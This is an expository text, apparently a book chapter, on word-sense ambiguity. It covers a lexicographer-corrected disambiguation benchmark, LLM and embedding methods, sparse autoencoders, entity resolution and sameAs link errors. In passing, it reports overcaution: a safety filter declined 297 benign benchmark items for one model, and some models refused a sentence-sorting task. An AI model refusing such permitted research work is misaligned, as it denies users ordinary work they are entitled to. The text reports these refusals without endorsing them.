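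### How three lexicographers corrected a benchmark

For years, the best specialised programs scored between 79% and 83% on the standard English benchmark, and researchers mostly blamed the programs for the errors. Alessandro Raganato and colleagues created the benchmark in 2017 by combining five older test sets. Marco Maru and colleagues corrected it in 2022, leaving 4,917 words in context. Philippov and colleagues, most of whom work for Glite, which makes a dictionary for learners of English, suspected that many labels were still wrong.

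Having experts check every item would have cost too much, so the team used language models to find suspicious ones. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered each item, and the team sent 363 items to review because at least six of the eight answers disagreed with the label. The three lexicographers worked separately and did not see the old label, the senses the models had chosen, or one another's answers. However, the software highlighted the senses that earlier annotators or programs had marked as plausible, without naming the source. This may have influenced the lexicographers, but the team did not measure whether it had.

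If at least two lexicographers chose the same sense, it became the label:

| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| All three chose the same sense | 124 |
| Two of the three chose the same sense | 183 |
| Removed: at least two could not answer | 27 |
| Removed: all three chose differently | 29 |

Of the 307 items that the team kept, 211 received a new label. With the other 56 removed, the corrected benchmark has 4,861 items.

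Some of the old labels were plain mistakes. In a sentence about American companies winning stakes in two of "the 10 auctioned fields", the label for "fields" was the sense for a piece of cleared and usually enclosed land. All three lexicographers chose the sense that covers oil fields. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", the label for "study" was the sense for the activity of investigating. The lexicographers chose the sense for a written report, because the study is called a report in the next sentence. "Study" can often be read either way, and the sentence alone doesn't settle which sense the writer meant.

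Other items had no right answer on the list. A columnist wished that political leaders were "mute", and the only sense offered was being unable to speak because of deafness. WordNet had no sense for people who choose to stay silent. An editor can easily add the missing sense, but somebody has to notice the gap first.

The 211 corrections don't give an error rate for the whole benchmark, because models picked the items for review and no expert checked a random sample of the remaining 4,554. Five model families that had no part in the selection unanimously disagreed with only 16 of the remaining labels, which is some indirect evidence that few errors are left.

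### The scores on corrected labels

Philippov and colleagues scored each system's answers against all three sets of labels. The figures are percentages of the same 4,861 items:

| System | 2017 labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| ConSeC, a specialised program from 2021 | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
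| Always the first-listed sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

Each row uses the same answers throughout, so about ten points of the language models' apparent error came from the labels. After the last correction, 190 of GPT-5.5's answers that had been marked wrong were marked right, and only 5 that had been marked right were marked wrong.

The bottom row matters because WordNet lists common senses first. A program that ignores the sentence and always picks the first sense is right 61.6% of the time, so a score of 70% would be poor. The language models also received the senses in this order and might have used it as a shortcut. When the team shuffled the senses, the first one was right only 25.2% of the time, but the scores of five leading models fell by just 0.23 points on average, because the models chose senses by meaning rather than position.

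GPT-5.5 had helped to choose which labels the experts reviewed, which could have given it an advantage. If so, it was small. The differences between the top three models are too small to be statistically reliable, and Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained 3.3 points from the last correction against GPT-5.5's 3.8. (Claude Opus 4.8 answered 297 items that Fable 5's safety filter had declined.)

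These were the strongest public models when the team ran the tests in June and July 2026, but newer ones have come out since. The task was also easier than the one a program faces when it reads a web page, because the models received the list of senses and only had to choose. Even so, a language model can usually pick the right sense of an English word from a list, which greatly weakens one old objection to ontologies, that no program can reliably turn ambiguous English words into unambiguous symbols.

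### Distinctions that experts do not reproduce

All three lexicographers chose the same WordNet sense for only 35.5% of the 363 disputed items. Fleiss's kappa was 0.537, which researchers conventionally call moderate agreement. The team had selected these items as suspicious, so agreement on ordinary items would probably be much higher. Words with many senses were the hardest. The lexicographers were unanimous on 52.5% of items with two candidate senses and 27% of those with eight or more.

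The kappa of 0.537 corrects for very little chance agreement (p_e is at most 0.017) because the calculation pools the senses of all the words, as if a lexicographer labelling "evidence" might have picked a sense of "field". When Philippov and colleagues allowed for guessing among each word's own senses, kappa fell to 0.43.

They then regraded the lexicographers' and models' existing answers, counting two senses as equal if a coarser inventory merged them. They used Glite's own inventory and three public ones: the Coarse Sense Inventory (CSI), which came from academic researchers; supersenses, which are WordNet's 45 broad categories, such as food and motion; and WordNet Domains, which sorts senses by subject, such as law and medicine. Model accuracy below is the average for the top three models on the 307 disputed items that kept a label.

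| Inventory | Experts' kappa | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet's own senses | 0.537 | 66.3% |
| Glite | 0.740 | 87.0% |
| CSI | 0.645 | 78.3% |
| Supersenses | 0.683 | 80.7% |
| WordNet Domains | 0.575 | 81.2% |

Some of this improvement is automatic, since merging senses can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse. To measure this effect, the team merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes as Glite's. Random merging raised the models' accuracy by 9 to 10 points, while Glite's groups raised it by 19 to 22. So about half of the gain comes from merging the senses that people and models confuse. Glite has a commercial interest in its inventory, but the public inventories also produced gains, though smaller ones.

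With coarser senses, models also agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with one another. With WordNet's senses, kappa averaged 0.55 between a model and a lexicographer and 0.60 between two lexicographers, a statistically significant difference. With Glite's senses, the figures were 0.812 and 0.805, which did not differ significantly. The models agreed far more with one another, at 0.932. Philippov and colleagues warn that this reflects shared biases as much as shared correctness. For example, all three models took "negotiation" in "a 180-page negotiation text" to mean a discussion, while the lexicographers all chose the activity of negotiating. Asking a second language model to check the first is therefore a weaker test than asking a second person.

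The farmland label for an oil field and the dispute over "evidence" both lower a program's score, but they need different remedies. Experts independently agree on the right label for the oil field, so somebody can correct the error. More careful reading won't settle the dispute over "evidence", because both lexicographers already read carefully. WordNet's editors could merge the two senses or add a rule for choosing between them, either of which would be a decision about the inventory. The limit comes from human disagreement, since a formal language can represent one sense of "evidence" or two equally well.

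Unlike a flat list of senses, an ontology can also keep both senses of "evidence" as subclasses of a wider sense, and use the wider sense when the text doesn't make clear which is meant. People seem to read this way. Kilgarriff describes a study by Göran Kjellmer of the noun "sanction", which can mean either punishment or approval. In some sentences neither meaning fits better than the other, and Kjellmer argued that readers then take the word to mean control or authority in general, until the context requires something more specific. The benchmark didn't offer a wider sense, so a system had to choose a specific one even where a sensible reader wouldn't.

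### Relabelling the training data

Specialised programs learn from labelled text, mostly from SemCor, a collection with 226,036 labelled words. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel the whole collection for $866. The new labels differed from the old ones on 21.3% of the words and on about 30% of the verbs. No expert checked these differences, so we can't treat them all as mistakes in SemCor.

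The better evidence comes from retraining three programs from 2020 and 2021 on the new labels, with nothing else changed. When ConSeC was trained on SemCor alone, its score rose from 82.3% to 87.6% on the 2022 test labels, and the other two programs gained 5.5 and 6.2 points. All three also gained between 2.4 and 3.4 points on the 2017 test labels, which people had produced long before GPT-5.5 existed. This suggests that the programs had not merely learned to imitate GPT-5.5. All of the gain came on words used in a sense other than the first one listed, where accuracy rose by 12 to 18 points. Accuracy fell slightly on words used in the first-listed sense. SemCor's annotators had apparently chosen the first sense too often, and the programs had learned to do the same.

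Faulty labels were therefore largely responsible for the limit that had held these programs back for years, and correcting them cost less than a thousand dollars. A small program that the team trained on the new labels scored 87.4% on the 2022 test labels. It costs about 13 cents per million words to run, compared with $10,700 for GPT-5.5 at its most accurate setting. Neither the relabelling nor the cheaper program helps with the word "evidence", because the experts disagree about it.

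### ConceptNet's ambiguous nodes

A knowledge graph can avoid choosing between word senses by leaving its words ambiguous. ConceptNet is a graph of everyday knowledge, such as the fact that a net is used for catching fish. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2017) describes a version with more than 8 million nodes and 21 million links. Each node is a word or phrase, usually with all its meanings together, so the English word "lead" has one node for the metal, the dog's leash and the act of leading. This lets a program extract statements from ordinary text without first deciding which sense each word has.

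This works well for judging how closely words are related. Speer and colleagues combined the graph with embeddings learned from text by moving the vectors of linked words closer together. The combined embeddings scored 56.1% on a set of analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. This tied with the best earlier system and was slightly below the average human test-taker's score. The embeddings were static, so they already had a single vector for all of a word's senses, and the graph added no further ambiguity.

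Giving several senses one node causes errors when a program draws conclusions from the graph. Suppose the graph contains the statements that lead is a metal and that a lead is used for walking a dog. Both are true, but they share a node, so a program that combines them will conclude that some metal is used for walking dogs. If it also has the rule that metals conduct electricity, it will conclude that a leather lead conducts electricity. ConceptNet can separate nouns from verbs where a source gives the part of speech, but the metal and the leash are both nouns. The format allows finer distinctions, but version 5.5 did not use them. To add them, someone would have to decide which sense each statement about lead refers to.

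## Word senses in learned vectors

Language models learn word vectors without being given a list of senses. Static embeddings such as word2vec's avoid the disputes over WordNet's list only by ignoring senses, so "tie" has the same vector whether it means a strip of silk, a drawn match or the act of making a knot. *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (2018), a survey by Jose Camacho-Collados and Mohammad Taher Pilehvar, calls this the "meaning conflation deficiency".

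### How a static vector mixes senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what the single vector contains. Imagine that someone marked every "tie" in the training text as tie₁ (clothing) or tie₂ (a drawn match), and that training then produced a vector for each. If tie₁ occurs f₁ times and tie₂ occurs f₂ times, the vector for the unmarked word is approximately their weighted sum:

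v_tie ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v_tie₁ + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v_tie₂.

The proof assumes a simplified model of text, in which each passage has a topic and the topic favours words whose vectors point in its direction. Under that model, a word's vector is the average of the vectors of the words around it, apart from a linear transformation that is the same for every word. Averaging over every use of "tie" therefore combines the average for its clothing sense with the average for its match sense, each weighted by that sense's share of the uses.

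Arora and colleagues tested the formula on artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for it. They then measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the predicted sum. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With 1,000 pairs, the average was 0.91 for GloVe, an alternative to word2vec. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77.

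Suppose 90% of the uses of "tie" refer to clothing, and the two sense vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vector for "tie" is then (0.9, 0.1). Its cosine similarity is 0.99 with the clothing sense and 0.11 with the match sense. If the senses were equally common, both similarities would be 0.71.

A similarity of 0.11 is hard to distinguish from chance. Word vectors often have 300 dimensions, where the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 0.06 above or below zero. More than 50 out of 2,000 random directions would match "tie" at least as well as its "drawn match" sense does.

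To recover the senses, Arora and colleagues looked for directions that many word vectors share. They found about 2,000, which they call atoms of discourse, and expressed each word's vector as a weighted sum of at most five. For "tie", the words nearest the five atoms included "trousers", "teams", "goalless", "cables" and "soprano". The "soprano" atom is a mistake, which is common for the fifth atom. Allowing more than five atoms per word did not help, because the extra atoms had weights so small that they looked like noise.

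In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) measured how common a sense has to be before a classifier can detect it in a word's vector. They used Wikipedia links, which show whether a particular "apple" is the fruit or the company, and sorted the meanings into 34 broad classes such as food and organization. They then tested whether classifiers could detect a word's classes from its vector alone. The classifiers usually detected common meanings, but their success dropped sharply for meanings that made up less than about 30% of a word's uses.

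Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also built vectors by adding up a word's sense vectors with equal weights. In one comparison this raised the classifiers' F1 score from 0.79 to 0.84, so a single vector can hold several meanings if the common ones don't outweigh the rest. However, the equal weights made the vectors worse at other tasks. A program that favours a word's most common meaning is usually right. In "the U.S. Attorney's Office announced Friday", a program mistook "Friday" for a place because there is a Friday Mountain.

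### How context gives each occurrence its own vector

The surrounding words can often restore the sense that a word's static vector obscures. If "goalless" has the vector (0, 1), adding it to (0.9, 0.1) gives (0.9, 1.1), which is closer to the match sense than to the clothing sense. *One Representation per Word* (2017) tested separate vectors for each sense of a word and found that they did no better than ordinary ones, even when the test sentences had sense labels. The paper suggests that combining ordinary vectors may be enough. According to *SemBench* (2026), early programs for writing definitions used only a word's static vector and had trouble with ambiguous words, so researchers began to supply a sentence as context.

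Language models combine vectors through a mechanism called attention. In simplified form, a layer replaces the vector x_i at position i with

x_i + Σ a_ij · V x_j,

where the sum runs over the positions j that the model can read, V is a table of learned weights, and a_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The layer calculates these shares by comparing x_i with each x_j, using further learned weights, and scales them to add up to 1. In "He wore a silk tie", the vector at "tie" can take a large contribution from "silk". In "The match ended in a tie", it can take one from "match".

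Before the first layer, both occurrences of "tie" have the same vector, apart from information about their positions. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* that any later difference in meaning must therefore come from the context. Their toolkit relies on this to compare words such as "current" in articles about physics, economics and geography.

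A word's vector also depends on the direction in which the model reads. Models that generate text usually read from left to right, so in "The tie was made of silk" the vector at "tie" contains nothing from "silk". BERT, a 2018 Google model that researchers still use in work on word senses, reads in both directions.

A program can use these vectors to choose senses if it has some sentences labelled with WordNet senses. It runs the sentences through the model, collects the vectors at "tie", and averages those that have the same label. For a new sentence, it picks the sense whose average is nearest to the new vector. The model needs no further training, but the program can choose only WordNet senses that appear in its labelled examples.

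### Searching for senses without a list

If the vectors for "tie" formed a few tight, well-separated clusters, the model would in effect contain an inventory of its own. Researchers often measure this with the silhouette coefficient. For each occurrence, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. The coefficient is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

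which is near 1 for a tight, isolated group and near 0 where groups overlap.

How well a model separates word senses depends on the layer. In a review, Marques and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Scott and colleagues examined three models that read from left to right. The two senses of an ambiguous word were most distinct in the middle layers and became more similar again by the last ones, even though the models' predictions kept diverging. A researcher who looked only at the final layer could conclude that the model barely distinguishes the senses.

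In a harder test, called word sense induction, a program clusters the vectors to try to recover the senses people recognise. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2025) argue in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* that earlier tests were unrealistic because they used mostly ambiguous words. They instead drew words at random from SemCor, the collection of text with WordNet labels, until they had about 10,000 occurrences each of nouns, verbs and adjectives. Many of these words have only one sense, and a program has to discover which ones. They used half the words to develop the methods and half for the final test.

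The scores below combine precision and recall, each averaged over all occurrences. For each occurrence, precision is the share of its cluster that has the same WordNet sense, and recall is the share of that sense's occurrences that are in the cluster.

| Method | Development words | Test words |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster per word | 73.6 | 74.4 |
| BERT vectors, clustered with extra sentences | 73.6 | 74.0 |
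| PolyLM, a model that learns sense vectors | 73.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o, asked to sort the sentences | 66.9 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B, asked to sort the sentences | 64.2 | not tested |
| BERT vectors, clustered with help from Wiktionary | 75.7 | 76.0 |

No method without a dictionary beat the rule of putting all of a word's uses in one cluster, with a partial exception for verbs, which tend to have more senses. On verbs in the development set, plain BERT vectors scored 65.8 and the rule scored 65.7.

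The rule is hard to beat partly because of the scoring. Suppose a word occurs ten times, nine of them in one sense. Putting all ten in a single cluster gives a precision of 0.82 and perfect recall, for a combined score of 0.90. A program that isolates the rare use but splits the other nine into groups of five and four has perfect precision and a recall of 0.56, so it scores only 0.71 despite finding a real sense that the rule misses. The results are therefore weak evidence about how much the vectors contain, but good evidence that their clusters don't match WordNet's senses well. The vectors also reflect grammar and subject matter, which can split one sense across clusters or bring two senses together.

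Mosolova and colleagues used Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers, in three ways. They trained BERT to give similar vectors to example sentences for the same sense. They added those sentences to the clustering and required examples of one sense to stay together. They also set the number of clusters to the number of senses Wiktionary lists, which helped most. With that number, the best system scored 75.7 on the development words. A similar system that estimated the number with silhouette coefficients scored 73.8, barely above the one-cluster rule. The vectors could group similar uses but were a poor guide to the number of groups.

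The poor results for GPT-4o and the Llama models are weaker evidence of what is possible today, because the models date from 2024 and had to sort all of a word's sentences at once. The Llama models could not keep track of more than about 300 sentences, and all three models sometimes refused the task or asked for a list of senses. Mosolova and colleagues suggest asking a model to propose the senses first and then assign the sentences to them, but did not test this.

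A language model can therefore use the right sense of "tie" in each sentence even though nothing in the model fixes how many senses the word has. It only has to compute a suitable vector for each sentence. The editors of an ontology must decide the number of senses in advance, because they can't attach a fact to a sense that has no identifier.

### Asking models to define words freely

If the fixed list of senses causes the errors, a model should do better without one. Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*. On the standard benchmark, GPT-4o chose the labelled WordNet definition 82.3% of the time. When it explained the meaning in its own words instead, an expert judged 96% of a sample of its explanations good. About 90% of dictionary-style definitions were acceptable. Across three sets of sentences,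 the best result for free explanations was 98%.

Many of GPT-4o's errors in choosing word senses came from fine distinctions. Meconi and colleagues examined 70 of these errors and classed only 25 as serious. The other 45 were borderline cases, such as taking "countries" to mean states when the labelled sense was the people who live in them.

The jump from 82% to 96% reflects the two tasks' different standards as well as understanding. An explanation can be good without settling which of two neighbouring senses applies. For example, a model could explain "evidence" in a court report as the facts that supported the verdict, and supporters of either WordNet sense might accept that. This is usually enough for a reader, but a program that has to store the result must still decide whether two differently worded explanations describe the same sense.

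Models can also list a word's senses when asked, but the answers vary. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) measured how often models' definitions indicated that a word has more than one sense. Llama 3.1 8B's definitions did so for 97% of English words but only 15% of French words and 5% of Chinese words. Further training raised all three figures to at least 98%. Still, a list that changes with the language, the wording of the request or the latest round of training is a poor substitute for stable identifiers.

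### Judging "same meaning or not"

Another way to avoid a list of senses is to ask only whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados introduced this as the word-in-context task in 2019. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) found that it was harder than choosing a sense, even though the answer is only yes or no.

They tested large and small versions of three open models (Llama 3, DeepSeek and Mistral) on 20 words with clearly different senses, such as "bank" and "crane". Here is the average accuracy of the six models, in percent:

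| Task | Answer only | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning or not, without a list | 74.9 | 78.5 |
| Same meaning or not, with a list of senses | 81.0 | 84.9 |
| Choose a sense from the list | 86.3 | 92.7 |

Guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no tasks. Giving the model a list of senses improved its answers. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the list showing how fine the distinctions should be, but acknowledge that information about the word in the definitions could explain some of the gain.

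The pattern of errors supports their explanation. Half the pairs had the same meaning, but without a list the models that answered directly said "different" 69% of the time. They recognised 94% of the pairs with different meanings and only 56% of those with the same meaning. For example, a model might distinguish a sports club from a club whose committee makes decisions, even though both were labelled as associations.

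In a version with WordNet's finer senses, people reviewed 140 of the models' answers that had been marked as errors and judged the model to be right in 76. Most of these cases had only one reviewer, who read the model's explanation before judging and may have been persuaded by it. Even so, the labels are clearly an unreliable standard at this level of detail, as they were for the lexicographers who disagreed over WordNet's senses.

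Accurate judgements about whether pairs of uses share a meaning might still not produce a consistent list of senses. Someone could reasonably say that "drive" means the same in "drive a nail" and "drive back invaders", because both involve pushing something, and the same in "drive back invaders" and "drive someone mad", because both involve forcing a change. The same person might deny that it means the same in "drive a nail" and "drive someone mad". A list of separate senses can't fit all three judgements, because it has to group "drive back invaders" with only one of the other uses or list it on its own. Distances between vectors can represent all three, because the vector for "drive back invaders" can lie between the other two.

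### Feature lists from sparse autoencoders

Researchers who want to know what a model has computed can't read the numbers in its vectors directly, because each number contributes to many unrelated meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

x ≈ x₀ + Σ f_i(x) · d_i.

Here x is the model's vector, x₀ is a constant, d_i is the direction for feature i, and f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is active. In the basic version, training minimises the error in rebuilding x plus a penalty on the total activity, so most features stay at zero. Arora's atoms of discourse came from a similar method, but a sparse autoencoder works on vectors that already include context. Ideally, each feature has one meaning that a person can recognise.

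Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested this on 1,112 pairs of sentences, using GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They checked whether the most active feature at a word was the same in both sentences when the word had the same meaning, and different when it didn't. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, the most active feature raised the probability of words such as "flight" and "gravity". For the space between someone's teeth, it raised the probability of "occupied" and "vacated". The method was less successful with "ball". For a formal dance, the most active feature raised the probability of "oons", which completes "balloons" and is unrelated to dancing.

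Longer lists of features separated meanings better, but the gains levelled off at about 64 features for each dimension of the model's vectors, or roughly 49,000 in all. Minegishi and colleagues also warn against scoring an autoencoder only on how often it separates different meanings. An autoencoder that activated features at random would score very well because it would almost never use the same feature twice, much like a dictionary that gave every occurrence of a word its own sense.

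The list of features also depends on the training objective. In *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026), an ordinary autoencoder for GPT-2 large had one feature for both meanings of "too", as in "too hot" and "me too". Levinson then penalized any feature that a second, smaller autoencoder could easily rebuild from a small set of shared directions. The new list had separate features for the two meanings and divided "let" into three, for suggestions, permission and phrases such as "let me now turn to".

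The finer list scored slightly better on average, but splitting the "too" feature produced two features that each scored lower than the original. Levinson had a language model use a description of each feature to tell real examples from altered ones, with scores from −1 to 1. The average rose from 0.230 to 0.248, while the combined "too" feature had scored 0.727 and its two replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174. It is also unclear whether splitting helps with other features. Earlier researchers had broken down a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "German" and "famous person", but Levinson grants that a single Einstein feature may still be useful.

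Sparse autoencoders therefore bring back the problem of how finely to divide meanings. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) says that a typical list has hundreds of thousands to millions of features, and that deciding whether they have separated the meanings depends on subjective human judgement. Researchers can at least retrain an autoencoder to get a finer or coarser list, without asking lexicographers to relabel a corpus. Several features can also be active at once and to different degrees, so a use of "evidence" could be partly legal and partly general, which WordNet's labels don't allow.

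The language model doesn't depend on any of these lists, since it computes with the original vectors. People who want to interpret the model or connect it to an ontology need to choose how fine-grained a list to use. For instance, to link the features for "too" to WordNet, someone would first have to choose between the list with one feature and the list with two.

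## Deciding when two identifiers name the same thing

In Wikidata, the identifier Q2887 distinguishes the capital of Chile from every other place called Santiago. GeoNames, a free database of places, has its own identifier for the city, and neither identifier shows that the two refer to the same place. Before a program can combine the two sets of facts, a person or another program has to match the identifiers, usually by comparing the labels that a reasoner ignores. Durusau (2025), in *I Know Why The Semantic Web Failed*, blames the Semantic Web for adding to this work by inviting people to create new identifiers at their own expense, although they prefer the names they already know.

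One identifier can also cover two things. Santiago has more than six million inhabitants, but the municipality at its centre, also called Santiago, has about 400,000. If a dataset has one identifier for both, either population could be right.

Opaque identifiers therefore move ambiguity from the words inside a store to the links between stores. Most things have no official registry that could resolve it, but some do. France gives every company a SIREN number, so anyone linking two datasets that record it can match firms by number.

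### What sameAs implies

OWL's relation sameAs states that two identifiers refer to one individual. In logical terms, x sameAs y is true if the interpretation assigns x and y the same member of the domain. Three rules follow:

- Symmetry: if x sameAs y, then y sameAs x.
- Transitivity: if x sameAs y and y sameAs z, then x sameAs z.
- Substitution: if x sameAs y, every triple that contains x is also true with y in its place.

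Suppose a travel site uses its own identifier, T1, for Santiago de Compostela in Spain, and a name-matching program wrongly adds the link T1 sameAs Q2887.

| Identifier | Facts before the link | Facts after the link |
|---|---|---|
| Q2887 | capital of Chile; located in Chile | capital of Chile; located in Chile; located in Spain; end of a pilgrimage route |
| T1 | located in Spain; end of a pilgrimage route | the same four facts |

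One wrong match can lead to others. If the ontology has a rule that a city is located in at most one country, the reasoner concludes that Chile and Spain are the same country instead of reporting an error, because OWL allows one thing to have several identifiers. If a country can have only one capital, the reasoner also concludes that Santiago and Madrid are the same city. It finds a contradiction only if somebody has stated that two of these things differ.

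A false merger can also come from two links that each look reasonable. For example, a dataset may use one identifier for both a city and its municipality, while Wikidata has a separate item for each. If the dataset declares its identifier equivalent to both items, transitivity makes the city and the municipality identical.

### Chains of links

Transitivity also makes many comparisons unnecessary. Comparing every pair among 1,000 records would take 499,500 comparisons. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) divides record matching into three steps. A program sorts records into blocks that might contain matches, compares the records within each block, and combines the matches into clusters. If record 1 matches record 2 and record 2 matches record 3, the program can group all three without comparing 1 with 3.

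However, a chain is right only if every link is right. If each link is right with probability 0.97 and errors are independent, a chain of twenty links has about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of being fully right. Such a chain joins 21 identifiers, which form 210 pairs. If only the link after the tenth identifier is wrong, the chain joins ten identifiers for one thing to eleven for another, so 110 of the 210 pairs are wrong.

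*Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) measured what happens when a program applies transitivity to its matches. The scores are F1 over pairs of records:

| Records | Without transitivity | With transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations of research papers) | 0.321 | 0.885 |
| Geo Settlements (places) | 0.889 | 0.771 |
| MB 200K (music) | 0.540 | 0.000 |
| NCV (voters) | 0.667 | 0.002 |

On Cora, where 99.7% of the program's matches were right in validation, transitivity recovered many matches the program had missed. On the music and voter records, it linked unrelated records through common values, producing huge clusters. One repair is to check each pair of clusters before merging them and refuse if any evidence counts against the merge. This raised the score on places to 0.972 and was nearly as good as transitivity on Cora, at 0.876, but the extra checks add back some of the work that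 transitivity saved.

Errors may not be independent either. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) tested language models on supplier records for 266 legal entities, using SIREN numbers as the answer key. Given one to sixteen correct records of a firm, the models had to decide whether another record, sometimes from a firm with a similar name, belonged with them. They accepted records more readily as the cluster grew, except when one record was enough to identify the firm. Where this effect occurs, errors become more likely as a cluster grows, so multiplying a constant 0.97 is too optimistic.

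### How people used sameAs on the web

Harry Halpin and colleagues (2010), in *When owl:sameAs Isn't the Same*, had judges examine 250 sameAs links from the web. About a fifth were wrong, and the judges often disagreed about whether a link expressed identity or only a close relationship. Publishers had used sameAs to join a thing to a document or picture representing it, or to join two different but very similar things. Later estimates put the share of wrong links nearer 3% or 4%.

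Even that rate is high enough to cause enormous mergers. In 2018 Wouter Beek and colleagues published sameAs.cc, a collection of about 559 million sameAs links from a 2015 crawl of the web, and computed the clusters that the links imply. The largest had 177,794 identifiers, including ones for Albert Einstein, Bolivia, Dublin, Coca-Cola and the empty string. Taken literally, the links imply that every identifier in the cluster names the same thing, which amounts to nearly 16 billion matching pairs. *Entity Resolution in Practice* suggests that transitivity is safe when more than 90% of a program's matches are right. That may work for a collection of citations, but at an error rate of 3%, sameAs.cc would contain about 17 million wrong links.

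### Weaker links and what they give up

Things that are only similar can be linked with weaker relations than sameAs, such as those in W3C's Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), a standard for thesauri and subject headings. The *SKOS Reference* shows why these are needed, using the concepts "love" and "adoration" from two thesauri. Joining them with sameAs gives each concept both preferred labels and places it in both thesauri, but with the SKOS relation closeMatch, each keeps its own label and thesaurus.

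A third way is to make identity relative to a context, defined as a list of properties. Two things count as the same in a context if they agree on every property in the list. Two brands of paracetamol can be the same for a pharmacist, who needs the ingredient and dose, but different for an accountant, who needs the price.

| Relation | Can a program follow chains? | Which facts carry over? |
|---|---|---|
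| sameAs | yes | all |
| exactMatch (SKOS) | yes | none |
| closeMatch (SKOS) | no | none |
| same in context C | yes, within C | those about the properties in C |

The weaker relations prevent some useful inferences along with the harmful ones. If "dogs" in one thesaurus exactly matches "domestic dogs" in a second, and a third has "pets" as a broader match for "domestic dogs", SKOS doesn't let a reasoner conclude that "pets" is broader than "dogs". Contexts require somebody to list the properties on which identifiers must agree, and they lose information when they are combined. If x and y are the same in C₁, and y and z are the same in C₂, then x and z need to agree only on properties that are in both lists, and there may be none.

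Another repair keeps sameAs but uses the structure of the graph to look for bad links. Joe Raad and colleagues (2018) divided each cluster into densely linked groups and treated a lone link between two groups as suspicious. This can separate identifiers for Barack Obama from identifiers for his administration. But a lone link may be correct, and removing it then loses every inference that depended on it. A mistake that many datasets have copied can also look well supported.

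### Linking names in text to identifiers

Entity linking raises the same question about a name in a text and an identifier in a store. Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Don't Train*, split the task into two steps. A search program retrieves 16 candidate entries, and a language model reads the passage with the candidates' descriptions and picks one or answers that none fits. The comparison below is with a specialised program that picks the entry with the most similar embedding. The language model, GPT-5.4-mini, chose from candidates that the same program had retrieved. The scores are F1, in percent:

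| Test | Embeddings alone | With GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine sets | 82.3 | 88.5 |
| Right entity has a more famous namesake | 66.3 | 83.8 |
| Little-known entities with distinctive names | 98.2 | 97.8 |

Entities that share a name were a bigger problem than obscure entities in these English tests. GPT-5.4-mini repeatedly linked "England" to the country, even when the text described a football match and the national team was among the candidates. It also linked a mention of the 1996 Asian Cup to the tournament in general instead of that year's edition. A reader would hardly notice either mistake, but a program that stored the first one would record a football defeat as a fact about the country.

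The models were also poor at detecting when the right entity was missing from the candidates. When the candidates came from a simple keyword search, GPT-5.4-mini detected only 45% of such cases and usually picked a wrong entity in the others. Polat and colleagues did not test names of things that have no identifier yet.

An entity's obscurity matters more in languages other than English. In *Think Before You Link*, Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026) gave systems texts with images in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil and Vietnamese, and asked for the English Wikipedia title of the entity mentioned. The best earlier system was right 81% of the time overall, but only 43% of the time on the 5% of entities with the fewest page views and 44% on the 5% with the fewest Wikidata statements. Lists of rare entities based on different measures shared only 37% of their members on average, so a test based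 on popularity alone would miss many of the failures.

Overall accuracy rose to 87.9% with a model that could both reason at length and search Wikipedia repeatedly, and accuracy on entities with articles in the fewest languages rose from 47.6% to 63.9%. Images also helped, as when a Japanese text mentioned only a cruise ship but the photograph showed "Diamond Princess" on the hull. According to Pengpun and colleagues, 72% of the remaining errors came from searches that failed to find the right entry. Better search could remove some of these errors, but it can't help when nobody has written a description of the entity.

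### Matching two ontologies

Ontology matching is the task of finding which classes and relations in two ontologies correspond. Researchers compare programs for this every year, and *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports a "performance plateau". On mouse and human anatomy, the best program had an F1 score of 0.941, but matching only identical names scored 0.766. On ontologies about organising conferences, the corresponding scores were 0.65 and 0.53.

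Programs did much worse when they also had to recognise when one class was broader or narrower than another, or overlapped with it. The best average F1 was about 19%, and on industrial product classifications no program averaged more than 10%. Partial matches like these are common because two groups of editors seldom divide a subject in the same way.

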